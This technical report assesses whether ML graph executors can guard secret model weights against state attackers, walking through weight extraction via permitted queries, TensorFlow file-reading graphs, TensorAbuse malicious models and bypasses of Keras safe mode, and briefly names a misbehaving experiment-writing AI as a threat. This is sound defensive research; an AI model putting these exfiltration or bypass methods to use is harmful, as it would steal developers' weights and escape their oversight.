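# Graph compilers and runtimes as trusted code against state-level attackers

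## Untrusted graphs and secret weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts, at great expense, until the model's answers are good. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the training expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, compares a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 with a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to run it. The thief also escapes any monitoring and restrictions the developer had built around the model.

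Laboratories therefore want few people and few programs to have access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, puts "least privilege" first among the defences, which means giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. But research requires broader access, because scientists who study a model constantly have to run new code on it, and AI systems now write some of that code.

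One way to reconcile the two is for research code to describe the calculation it needs and pass that description, called a computation graph, to a separate program, called the executor, which holds the weights and runs the calculation. Four existing systems could serve as the executor. XLA is a compiler that began at Google. TorchInductor is the compiler inside PyTorch, the most common research framework. ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's engine for models in the ONNX exchange format, and TensorFlow is an older Google framework with a large library of ready-made routines. Their developers focused mainly on speed and breadth. It is unclear whether any of the four is small and hardened enough to guard a secret, especially when the graph may come from a hostile state.

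### From Python to the processor

A toy model is enough to show the parts. A researcher writes three lines of Python:

```
h = x @ W    # matrix multiplication
y = h + b    # addition
r = y[i]     # index lookup
```

Here x is the input, a list of two numbers. W is a table of weights with two rows and three columns, and b is a list of three more weights. If x = [1, 2], W = [[3, 0, 1], [1, 4, 2]] and b = [1, −1, 0], the multiplication gives [5, 8, 5], the addition gives [6, 7, 5], and the lookup with i = 1 returns 7, because positions count from zero. Arrays like these are called tensors. A tensor's shape lists its size along each dimension, so W has shape (2, 3). Each of the three steps is called an operation.

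Instead of having Python do this arithmetic, a framework can run the three lines on placeholders and record each operation. This record is the graph, which here consists of three operations joined by the tensors that pass between them. The framework can then write the graph to a file or a network message as plain data, in the form of a list of operation names, settings and links.

The executor reads that data back into memory and works out the shape of every result, a step called shape inference, before it calculates anything. Multiplying a list of two numbers by a (2, 3) table gives three numbers, adding a list of three to that still gives three, and the lookup gives one. The executor reserves memory based on these shapes, so if shape inference gives 3 numbers and the later calculation produces 300, the extra numbers overwrite whatever is next in memory.

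A runtime then goes through the graph in order and calls a precompiled routine, or kernel, for each operation. (This report calls the core of an operating system the "operating-system kernel".) A graph compiler instead generates new machine code for each graph, often merging operations so that one kernel can multiply, add and look up values without storing the intermediate results. ONNX Runtime and TensorFlow's kernels follow the runtime design, while XLA and TorchInductor are graph compilers. In both designs, a driver starts the kernel on the processor, which for large models is usually a graphics processor (GPU) or similar accelerator.

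The risk is in the lookup. To find y[i], a kernel takes the address where y begins and adds four bytes for each position. With i = 1 it reaches the 7, but with i = 1,000,000 it reaches an address about four million bytes further on, in memory that belongs to something else, possibly another table of weights. Unless a programmer wrote a check, the kernel returns whatever bytes it finds there. This out-of-bounds read can disclose a secret. An out-of-bounds write causes memory corruption, which a skilled attacker can sometimes use to take control of the whole program.

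### Who holds the weights

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working version of this division. NNsight, a Python library, and NDIF, a remote service, let researchers examine and alter the internals of models too large for their own machines. When the researcher's block of Python ends, NNsight turns it into a graph and sends it to NDIF's server as JSON (a plain text format). A very large model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is split across many processors, each of which receives the full graph but handles only its own part of the weights. NDIF then gathers the results, and the researcher can fetch the values the code marked for saving.

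NDIF serves open-weight models, so its server has no secret weights to protect. A laboratory that uses the same design to keep its weights secret needs much more from the server. The laboratory's research code would run on machines that cannot reach the weights, and would submit graphs and inputs to the executor. The executor would run them and return limited results, such as a score or a few of the model's internal values.

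The executor must be trusted even when the weights are encrypted. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the calculation needs full access to the weights, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for models of this size. The weights must therefore be decrypted in memory that the executor can read. Within a single program, the code that parses the graph normally has the same memory access as the code that multiplies by W, so an attacker who takes over the parser can read the weights. The trusted code base, meaning the code that has to behave correctly for the weights to stay secret, therefore includes the parser, shape inference, the steps that rearrange the graph for speed, the code generator, the memory allocator and every kernel that a graph can call. It also includes the mathematical libraries under the kernels and the GPU driver, much of which comes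 from other companies.

Research on weight theft sometimes assumes that this software can be trusted. *CloakLM* (2026), which addresses spying by other machines and devices on the same hardware, treats the serving software as trusted because it is the provider's own. That assumption is reasonable when users send text but much weaker when they send programs.

Confidential computing uses special hardware to isolate a program from the rest of the machine and produce a signed proof of which code is running, but this proof does not show that the code is free of flaws. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, lists an unnecessarily large trusted code base among the risks of these systems. It warns that moving an unmodified environment into the protected area may be less secure than dividing the work so that little code touches the secret.

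### The attacker

In this threat model, the attacker writes the whole graph, chooses every input, and wants a copy of the weights. Crashing the executor is at most a nuisance. The attacker could gain this control without an insider's help, through a compromised workstation, a poisoned software package, or an AI system that writes experiments and has gone wrong or come under someone's control.

All four systems publish their source code, so an attacker can study it, run private copies and test malformed graphs on them until an attack works reliably. The laboratory sees none of this testing, and may see only the one graph that the attacker finally submits.

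The attacker also has zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about. In 2024 RAND put their market price at between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, and cited an earlier study in which the median zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after its discovery. States need not buy them one at a time; China requires researchers to report such flaws to the government before they tell the affected company. RAND's analysts consider having many zero-days different in kind from having a few, because defences that stop an attacker with two may fail against one with fifty. They quote the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and finding a bug in it is a detail. An executor that accepts arbitrary graphs has a very large attack surface.

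RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, tampered hardware and armed break-in, and a perfect executor would block only a few of them. The argument for studying the executor separately is that strong defenses elsewhere do not make up for a flaw in it.

### Security Level 5

RAND's analysts interviewed some thirty experts and sorted defences into five levels according to the attacker each could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 most standard operations by leading state groups. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Some of the experts thought Level 3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously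 hinder the strongest states.

RAND advises that from Level 3 upwards, well below SL5, any code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. The same publication lists TensorFlow, PyTorch and CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming GPUs) as platforms unlikely to be secure, because they can have sprawling dependencies and be too flexible. This is a line or two in a list of examples, not an audit. It also covers whole platforms, whereas a laboratory could deploy a narrower part of one.

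The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and laboratory staff, is turning SL5 into a standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that current best practice at the leading laboratories falls short of SL5. The first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The full budget would buy 400 zero-days at RAND's top price of $2.5 million each.

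Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Only software on an approved list may run in an enclave, and to be approved it must pass tests rigorous enough for a state-level threat and be cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves. It places experiments that AI models write and run outside them, in confined machines with few privileges.

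This rule is hard to apply to submitted graphs. If a graph counts as code, someone must test and sign each one, and the quick experiments that motivated the arrangement would end. If it counts as data, only the executor needs a signature, but then a stranger's unreviewed program runs on the weights, and the only assurance is the quality of the executor. Graph compilers make the problem more obvious because they turn each new graph into machine code that did not exist when the reviewers signed the compiler.

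Other plans for SL5 avoid the problem by giving up flexibility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run finished models, with minimal purpose-built components, fixed software and mathematical proofs for the critical parts. RAND's researchers believe proven technology is enough to build them today, but concede the fixed software and limited connections restrict general use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth among the most important projects. A general graph executor takes the opposite approach, since researchers value it for running calculations that nobody foresaw.

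### Two ways to lose the weights

A hostile graph can break the executor, as the lookup at position 1,000,000 might. It can also compute something that reveals the weights, even if the executor works correctly.

An attacker can extract the toy model's weights without exploiting any flaw. If x = [0, 0], the multiplication gives zeros, so lookups at positions 0, 1 and 2 return the three numbers in b. With x = [1, 0] the lookups return the first row of W plus b, and with x = [0, 1] they return the second row plus b. Nine valid requests recover all nine weights. Real models have far more weights and many layers between input and output, but an attacker who writes the graph can skip the layers and request a weight tensor directly, or hide the request in a harmless-looking sum.

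Better programming can stop a graph from breaking the executor, but it can't stop a graph from leaking secret weights through permitted operations. Preventing such leaks requires limits on what a graph may compute and how much data may leave. If the code that enforces these limits runs inside the executor, a flaw in the executor can undo them too.

### Five tests

The first thing to check is the size of the trusted code, because people can't vouch for code they haven't read. RAND says that at Level 4 the security-critical surface should be small enough for people to harden, review, monitor and attack all of it, often by hand. This is feasible for a few thousand lines of code but not for a few million, at least by ordinary means of review.

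Even a large program can be designed to have defined behaviour on bad input. Given i = 1,000,000, an executor can reject the graph, substitute the nearest valid position, or deliberately stop the process (in TensorFlow, a CHECK failure). None of these exposes the weights, although stopping the process lets an attacker interrupt other people's work. The weights are at risk when the designers didn't specify what should happen and the kernel reads whatever is at that address.

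A long list of published flaws in a graph compiler or runtime may reflect bad code or years of diligent searching, and a short list may only mean that few people looked. It is more informative to know what kind of flaws they are, whether a graph alone can trigger them, and whether searches with new tools still find the same kind.

Maintainers' promises determine how they respond when someone discovers a flaw. If they tell users to run only graphs from people they trust, they will consider a flaw that only a hostile graph can trigger an ordinary bug. They may fix it slowly and without warning users. A laboratory that uses the executor as a security boundary would then be relying on protection the maintainers never promised.

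The last test, containment, assumes that the executor has already failed. The usual remedy for risky software is a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach after an attacker takes it over. Sandboxes mostly protect the rest of the machine. Here the secret weights are inside with the program, so the sandbox protects them only as far as it controls how many bytes leave, in what form and to whom.

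## How much code has to be trusted

All four systems are far too large for people to review by hand. Debian, a volunteer project that packages free software for Linux, counts about 900,000 lines of C++, 83,000 of C and 1.28 million of Python in PyTorch 2.6.0, from early 2025. OpenNN's newer *Source lines of code* gives 834,319 lines of C and C++ for PyTorch 2.12.0 and 1,792,182 for TensorFlow 2.21.0. OpenNN is a rival library with only 34,926 lines, so its developers have a reason to favor this measure, but they list the folders they counted so that anyone can repeat the count.

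The totals depend heavily on what is counted. OpenNN's makers left out tests, outside libraries and all Python code. Debian counts whole source packages, including tests, but removes some bundled libraries from PyTorch, such as the XNNPACK kernels. Its build list for PyTorch names other libraries that Debian packages separately, such as the oneDNN mathematical library. Open Hub, a site that analyses public code, counts TensorFlow's entire repository.

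Two rows below also cover compilers underneath the four systems. LLVM is a general toolkit for building compilers that XLA uses to produce machine code for CPUs and GPUs. Triton is a language and compiler for GPU kernels, and TorchInductor normally generates its GPU code in Triton.

| Software | Date | Lines of code | Left out | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.12.0 | May 2026 | 834,319 C and C++, plus 86,257 in GPU files | Tests, Python, outside libraries | OpenNN |
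| PyTorch 2.6.0 | Early 2025 | 900,333 C++; 82,710 C; 1,278,832 Python | Outside libraries and some bundled ones | Debian |
| TensorFlow 2.21.0 | 2026 | 1,792,182 C and C++ | Tests, Python, outside libraries, XLA | OpenNN |
| TensorFlow, whole repository | 2025 or earlier | 3,132,877 C++; 35,961 C; 805,360 Python | Libraries fetched during the build | Open Hub |
| ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 | Late 2025 | 3,222,136 C++; 114,318 C; 188,267 Python | Outside libraries | Debian |
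| LLVM 22.1.0 (release candidate) | Early 2026 | 8,097,959 C++; 1,558,322 C; 1,103,393 assembly | Little; includes much that graph compilers never use | Debian |
| XLA | – | No recent separate count | – | – |
| Triton 3.8.0 | August 2026 | No recent count | – | – |

ONNX Runtime and TensorFlow each have a little over three million lines of C++ by the counts that include tests. ONNX Runtime appears almost twice as large only if its count includes tests and TensorFlow's does not.

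XLA's size is harder to estimate because the OpenXLA project's code sits in TensorFlow's folder for third-party software. Open Hub's line count for TensorFlow includes that folder, but OpenNN's does not. The difference between the counts is about 1.4 million lines, which covers XLA, the tests of both projects and everything else in the folder. Since the counts come from different versions, this is at best a rough upper limit on XLA's size.

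LLVM's total is the least useful because it includes compilers for C, C++ and Fortran, a debugger and many tests. Its growth is more informative. Debian counts 478,000 fewer lines of C++ in the previous major release, version 21.1.8, so even a team that had reviewed all of LLVM would soon have a lot of new code to read.

Counts of C++ also miss most of TorchInductor, which is written mainly in Python. Between PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, Debian's count of C++ fell by 200,000 lines while its count of Python rose by more than 570,000. Python checks list bounds, so a mistake in Python code seldom corrupts memory directly. But TorchInductor's Python code generates the C++ and Triton code that runs on the weights. If it calculates an index incorrectly, any resulting out-of-bounds access occurs in the generated kernel.

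### Beneath the executor

On Nvidia hardware, all four systems depend on software whose source code is mostly unpublished. Nvidia's closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN provide fast kernels for matrix multiplication and other common operations. A graph compiler that generates its own kernels usually outputs PTX, a portable assembly language, which Nvidia's closed assembler, ptxas, translates into instructions for a particular GPU. The driver then loads those instructions and sets up the GPU's memory. Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the operating-system kernel, but not for the part that runs in the executor's process or for the GPU's firmware.

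None of this appears in the table. Debian's package page for PyTorch describes a CPU-only version, and ONNX Runtime's build instructions require a separate copy of Nvidia's CUDA toolkit for a GPU build. But a hostile graph reaches all of it. The attacker chooses the sizes of the matrices that go to cuBLAS and, if a graph compiler is used, also influences the text that ptxas parses. A laboratory can test and confine these components, but it can't review their source unless Nvidia shares it. A foreign intelligence service may be willing to steal that source.

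Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, do not use Nvidia's software. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how XLA translates a graph for TPUs, first from whole-tensor operations into a lower-level form with explicit loops and memory transfers, then into machine instructions. Google can read all the source code for these steps. Other laboratories receive the TPU part of XLA only as a compiled library, so for them it is another closed component.

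### Small enough to prove

seL4, an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney, is the best-known example of code built to be small. In 2009, when the group finished its first proof that the code matched its specification, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was itself 200,000 lines long. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it.

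The group has since extended the proofs to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Some assumptions still remain, according to seL4's website. seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts the proofs at 1.3 million lines and reports no violation of a proved property since 2009. Those properties include confidentiality, meaning information does not flow between programs without authorisation.

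seL4 had 9,300 lines of code in 2009. PyTorch has about 90 times as much C and C++ code, and TensorFlow has about 190 times as much. Even PyTorch's core library, c10, has 50,487 lines, more than five times as many as seL4. At seL4's 2009 ratio of about 27 lines of proof for each line of C, a proof for PyTorch would need some 22 million lines. Automated provers may make those lines much easier to produce than they were in 2009. Someone would still have to specify exactly what each PyTorch operation should do for every data type and shape, and no such specification exists.

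The comparison is limited because seL4 isolates programs from one another and does no tensor arithmetic. A laboratory could run an executor on seL4 and still have all of the executor's code in the same enclosure as the weights.

### From shipped code to reachable code

A single graph uses only part of the code a developer ships. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examines 15 machine-learning containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and reports that up to 80% of some containers was unnecessary. But that figure is for honest workloads. An attacker can request operations that no researcher uses, with rare data types and empty or enormous shapes, and has good reason to do so because few people will have tested them.

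The amount of reachable code therefore lies between what benign graphs use and what the developer ships, and a laboratory can make both an upper and a lower estimate of it. For the upper estimate, engineers list every operation the executor accepts and find the kernels that carry out each one on the hardware in use. An analysis tool then follows every function call from the graph parser and those kernels. This overestimates the amount because the tool has to include calls that never happen, especially where the program chooses which function to call at run time. For the lower estimate, engineers run many varied graphs, including malformed ones, and record which lines execute.

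Suppose the analysis gives 400,000 lines and the recording 150,000. The reviewers then need to know more about the other 250,000 lines. For each part, they can try to construct a graph that reaches it, show that no graph can, or remove it from the build. Neither estimate includes the closed libraries.

OpenNN's figures allow a cruder estimate for PyTorch. About 419,000 lines are in the folder that holds the tensor operations and 50,000 are in the core library. Most of the rest connects PyTorch to Python or supports training. An executor that only runs finished models could perhaps do without much of that code, leaving about 470,000 lines, still 50 times the size of seL4. Supporting research graphs that compute gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust weights) would require restoring some of the removed code.

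Restricting the operations reduces the trusted code less than one might expect from the toy model. Even its three operations depend on the parser, shape inference and the memory allocator. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows a tensor operation from Python to its C++ kernel, through layers that convert types and choose the hardware. Removing kernels does not shrink this shared code, which nearly every graph passes through.

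Limiting the size of graphs would not help much either. In a sample of about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems, Cano and colleagues found that more than 40% had over 10,000 operations, even counting each merged kernel as one. A limit high enough to allow such graphs would let an attacker use thousands of operations to arrange memory before triggering a flaw.

### Builds that leave code out

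Mobile developers already know how to remove unused code from their software, because they want small downloads. ONNX Runtime's guide to custom builds describes several reductions that a laboratory can combine. A reduced-operator build contains only the kernels on a list. ONNX Runtime's *Reduced operator config file* explains how to generate that list from a set of models with a script and then edit it by hand. Type reduction also removes support for unused data types, such as the integer version of an addition operator that the models use only on floating-point numbers.

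A minimal build also drops the code that reads ordinary ONNX files and rearranges graphs for speed. It accepts only ONNX Runtime's own ORT format, which a converter produces beforehand. Developers can disable exceptions, C++'s usual way of recovering from errors, so that the program logs the problem and stops, which suits a laboratory that can tolerate crashes but not leaks.

ONNX Runtime's guide gives no sizes for these builds, but comparable figures exist for LiteRT, the small runtime that grew out of TensorFlow for phones. TensorFlow's *Reduce LiteRT binary size* reports what remains after a selective build, which registers only the operations that given models need. These are the sizes for 64-bit Arm processors:

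| Model | LiteRT runtime and kernels | Additional TensorFlow kernels |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (image classification) | 383 kB | None |
| SPICE (pitch of a sound) | 422 kB | 2,299 kB |
| I3D (video classification) | 274 kB | 2,340 kB |

Debian's CPU-only package of PyTorch's native library is 61.5 MB compressed. The MobileNet build is about 160 times smaller, though it runs one small model on a phone, while the PyTorch library runs almost any model. The savings shrink quickly for the models in the other two rows, which both need a few operations that LiteRT lacks. Including those operations from the full TensorFlow adds more than five times the size of the LiteRT library itself.

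PyTorch's counterpart is ExecuTorch, a runtime for phones and small devices. According to PyTorch's documentation, a selective build can omit operations and data types that an exported model does not use.

All of these tools start from a known set of models, whereas research graphs are new by definition. A laboratory would have to choose the allowed operations in advance, perhaps from a year of its researchers' graphs, and make people ask when they need another. That seems workable for research that mostly recombines familiar operations, but it would frustrate anyone inventing new ones. The builds also target phones and web pages, and the basic minimal build supports only hardware back ends whose kernels are fixed in advance, such as the CPU, the example in ONNX Runtime's guide. A laboratory that wanted an equally small executor for a rack of GPUs would have to do much of the work itself.

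### Compiling away from the weights

Another way to shrink the trusted code is to compile the graph ahead of time on a machine that has no weights. The toy graph's shapes are known before any weights are present, so one computer can produce the finished kernel and send it to another that only loads and runs it. XLA and TorchInductor both support ahead-of-time compilation. The machine with the weights then doesn't need a graph compiler, LLVM, Triton or an assembler.

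Compiling on a separate machine that holds no weights reduces the amount of trusted code when the laboratory's own staff wrote the graph, but a hostile graph can undo much of that gain. An attacker who takes over the compiler finds no weights on the first machine, but can make the compiler produce any machine code, which the second machine will run with access to the weights. A signature on the kernel would show only that it came from the laboratory's compiler. The compiler therefore stays in the trusted code base unless something checks its output or limits what the kernel can access.

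ONNX Runtime's *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization* explains that minimal builds leave out some or all of the optimiser because conversion has already optimised the model. The converter's output is still a graph, so the machine with the weights can check it from scratch, as if an attacker had controlled the converter. Checking a short list of known operations is much easier than checking arbitrary machine code. The model runs somewhat more slowly, however, because a fixed set of kernels can't merge operations as freely as a compiler can.

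### The chance of at least one flaw

A simple formula connects the amount of code to the risk. Let N be the number of reachable lines in millions, and d the average number of exploitable flaws per million lines. The expected number of flaws is then dN. If flaws occur independently of each other, the chance of having none is exp(−dN), so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−dN).

With half a million reachable lines and one flaw per million, dN is 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and P is about 39%.

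Nobody knows d for these systems. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports a historical density of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines, or over 1,000 per million, in many of Android's C and C++ components. That figure includes flaws that engineers have since fixed and many that an attacker who can only submit a graph couldn't use. The values of d below are much lower and are illustrations, not estimates.

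| Reachable lines | d = 0.1 | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about the size of seL4) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the same formula, dN must stay below about 0.01 to keep the chance of a flaw below 1%. An executor with 500,000 reachable lines would then need a density of at most one exploitable flaw per 50 million lines, about 50,000 times lower than the historical density in those Android components. At one flaw per million lines, the executor could have only 10,000 reachable lines.

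A laboratory can lower d as well as N, and its choice of programming language may matter more than how much code it removes. Google (2025) reports about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Android's Rust code as in its C and C++. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. If the same ratio held for an executor, a million lines of Rust would have about as many of these vulnerabilities as a thousand lines of C++. The Rust code may also have fewer because it is newer and its authors were more careful, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of a thousand.

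Small size alone doesn't make code secure. Heiser, in *seL4* (2026), notes that conventional operating-system kernels are typically a thousand times larger than microkernels such as seL4, but also points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial systems that use microkernels but lack seL4's proof. Heavy testing doesn't rule out bugs either. XLA has more than 40,000 unit-test definitions, which expand to nearly 200,000 test cases, yet searches by Cano and colleagues led to fixes for 142 further compiler bugs, with another 103 findings under review. They were mainly looking for wrong numerical results, so these totals don't measure how many ways there are to steal weights.

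The assumption that flaws are independent is also doubtful. Programmers copy code, so a missing check in one kernel often recurs in twenty similar ones. For the same average number of flaws, this clustering makes the chance of a flawless executor somewhat higher than the formula gives. It also means an attacker who finds one flaw knows where to look for the next.

The formula covers only mistakes. If the executor accepts an operation whose documented purpose is to read a file, an attacker can use it as intended, and it adds nothing to d because it is not a mistake.

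## Graph operations that read files or run other code

TensorFlow has many operations that read files, write files or use a network, because its graphs can describe a whole program, including loading data and saving results. One of them, ReadFile, takes a file name and returns the file's contents as a tensor. Suppose the toy model runs in TensorFlow. The executor has to load W and b, so it has permission to read the file that contains them. A graph containing only ReadFile and that file's name could return all nine weights at once. Cutting the machine off from the internet wouldn't prevent this, because the bytes leave as the graph's result.

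TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.WriteFile* writes given contents to a named file and creates the file and its folders if they don't exist. An attacker who can write files can often get code to run even without an operation that starts a program directly, because other programs on the machine will later load some of those files and execute the instructions in them.

TensorFlow graphs can also call Python functions. According to TensorFlow's *tf.numpy_function*, the saved graph doesn't include the function's code, and the function has to be in the same process that runs the graph. A stranger's graph therefore can't be used to supply new Python code this way. At most, it could call functions that the executor's program had already set up. The file operations are more dangerous because they require only the executor's permissions.

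TensorFlow's developers warned in an older version of their security policy that a running graph may read and write files, use the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. In the current policy, they tell users to assume that a process that loads an untrusted graph "effectively executes arbitrary code". They also warn that TensorFlow's server for distributed computing, which they intend only for internal networks, runs any graph it receives without checking it.

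### Operations with hidden abilities

A laboratory could easily forbid operations with names like ReadFile. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious ones. They call the resulting attack TensorAbuse. Its usual victim is someone who downloads a model from a public website and runs it.

Zhu and colleagues first looked for TensorFlow's persistent programming interfaces, which TensorFlow saves into the model file and runs again on any machine that loads it. An attacker can't use an interface that exists only in the author's Python script, because it isn't saved with the model. The researchers found 1,083 persistent interfaces in TensorFlow 2.15.0, though most of them may be harmless. They then used large language models to work out what each one can do, and sorted the abilities into five main kinds, including file access and network messaging. They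 used 20 of the interfaces to make five building blocks for attacks, and combined those into four test models.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes what the four models did. One read a sensitive file, such as a private login key, and sent it to the attacker's server. Another revealed only the victim's network address, by contacting the server. A third planted a Python file that other programs would load in place of a common library. The fourth added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine and sent the attacker the user name. All four acted when the victim asked the model for a prediction, so loading the file and looking at it would have revealed nothing.

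Zhu and colleagues tested the models against the checks at Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, two websites for sharing models, and against ModelScan, a separate scanning program. None of the three detected any of the attacks.

In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a language model the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 and tools for searching the documentation and the web, then checked its findings by hand. They found a message-printing operation that can append to a file, a debugging operation that can send a tensor to another machine, and an operation that fills a lookup table from a text file. A scanner that searches for suspicious names will miss any of these operations that aren't already on its list.

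The list of operations is more convincing than Nabeel and Starov's two demonstration models. Both models pass data through Python functions, whose code TensorFlow doesn't save with the graph, so the models may not work on another machine as printed. The same doubt doesn't apply to Zhu and colleagues' four models, because Digregorio and colleagues ran them all and observed the attacks.

Commercial scanners have started to flag saved models that contain obviously risky operations. Palo Alto Networks' rule *PAIT-TF-301* detects operations such as WriteFile, and its rule *PAIT-TF-302* detects ReadFile. For both, the company advises users to avoid TensorFlow's saved-model format if they can. TensorFlow's developers see no good way to detect a malicious graph.

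Digregorio and colleagues instead monitored models with a tool that records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel, for example to open a file. Benign models make very few kinds of system call, and matrix arithmetic makes none. A list of 4 to 21 permitted entries was enough for each framework and stage (loading a model or running it). The tool caught the four TensorAbuse models and 27 other test attacks. When the researchers used it while loading 77,974 models from Hugging Face, it flagged 23, all of which were malicious.

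This is encouraging for a laboratory, which could block nearly all file and network access once the executor has loaded its weights. But like a sandbox, the tool mostly protects the rest of the machine. A graph that copies weights from the executor's own memory into its result makes no unusual system call. Digregorio and colleagues also don't claim that their tool would withstand an attacker who tries to evade it, as a state would.

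### What the files contain

Before an executor can run a graph, it has to read the file or message containing it, and some formats let the sender run code at that point. The worst of these is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save models. The table below is based mainly on that comparison. Its last row comes from *Vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats*, a list by the security company Snyk.

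| Format | Contents | What a hostile file can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted (PyTorch, scikit-learn) | Whole Python objects | Run any code during loading, by design |
| Pickle, restricted (PyTorch's `weights_only=True`) | Weights | Build tensors and simple values, unless the loader has a flaw |
| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | Graph and weights | Use TensorFlow's file and network operations |
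| .keras | Layers described in JSON, and weights | Run code if safe mode is off or has a flaw |
| HDF5 (older Keras models) | Layers and weights | Run code during loading, in versions before 3.11.3 even with safe mode on |
| ONNX | Graph and weights | Use the predefined operations and any the user has added |
| SafeTensors | Weights | Run no code during loading |

Snyk's list reports no problem with SavedModel because Snyk's researchers asked only whether reading the file can run code. This is consistent with TensorFlow's policy, since reading a SavedModel is fairly harmless and the danger comes from the operations in the graph. Snyk lists ONNX as able to carry code that runs during loading, but Digregorio and colleagues think this is unlikely because ONNX graphs can contain only a limited set of operations, unless someone extends the set with outside libraries.

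The 2025 study focused on two formats whose developers promised both complete models and security. Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow and other frameworks, has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block hidden Python code. Skops, a format for scikit-learn, a library for older machine learning methods, requires the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object. Both store a model's structure as JSON instead of pickle. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code by hand and found six zero-days, three in each, all of which allowed a file to run arbitrary code during loading.

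In the first Keras flaw, a file could name a Python function from outside Keras as one of the model's layers, and the loader would fetch and call it. Keras's developers then limited the loader to names from a short list of trusted modules, mostly their own. The researchers got around the list with functions inside those modules, including one that turns safe mode off. In the third case, the loader silently ignored the safe-mode setting for older HDF5 files.

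Two of the Skops flaws arose because the loader checked one part of an object's description and acted on another. The third was in a function that prepares a model's documentation. If a model file wasn't in the Skops format, this function loaded it as an unrestricted pickle without warning the user. The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws.

Several weeks after details of the six flaws became public, the researchers uploaded an attack for each one to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Hugging Face's scanners marked three of the files as unsafe and two as safe, and never finished scanning the sixth. The two files marked safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The scanners also marked harmless Keras models that contained a custom function as unsafe.

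Names like "safe mode" also mislead experienced people. In the same study's survey of 53 practitioners, 44 worried about code execution when a sample program loaded a Keras model with safe mode off, but only 8 worried when it was on. The sample is small, but a laboratory's engineers could easily make the same mistake. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considers safe mode a security boundary, and that a truly safe version isn't really possible in Python.

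Using JSON therefore doesn't make a graph safe to accept. NDIF, the remote research service described earlier, also receives graphs as JSON, and its security depends on what the server does with the names in them. Combining formats creates further gaps. Digregorio and colleagues reported in 2026 that a Keras model could include a layer that loads a TensorFlow SavedModel. This layer bypassed safe mode and gave the model access to TensorFlow's file operations.

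A weights file can be dangerous even if it contains no code. Mondoo's *GHSA-3m4q-jmj6-r34q* describes a flaw in how Keras 3.11.3 handled HDF5 weight files, which can refer to data stored in other files. A malicious file could make the loader copy the bytes of another file on the machine into the model's tensors, and the attacker could then recover them by running the model. Safe mode didn't cover this. An executor that loaded a researcher's tensors in this format might fill them with the laboratory's secret weights.

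### PyTorch's restricted loader

Researchers often need to send their own tensors, such as a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. In PyTorch, they would normally send a checkpoint. According to PyTorch's documentation, this is an archive with the raw numbers in separate files and a pickle that describes how to assemble them. The setting `weights_only=True` makes PyTorch read the pickle with a restricted loader, which accepts tensors and simple values and blocks imports of other code. PyTorch's developers say in the policy for version 2.6.0 that users must never load an untrusted checkpoint without this setting.

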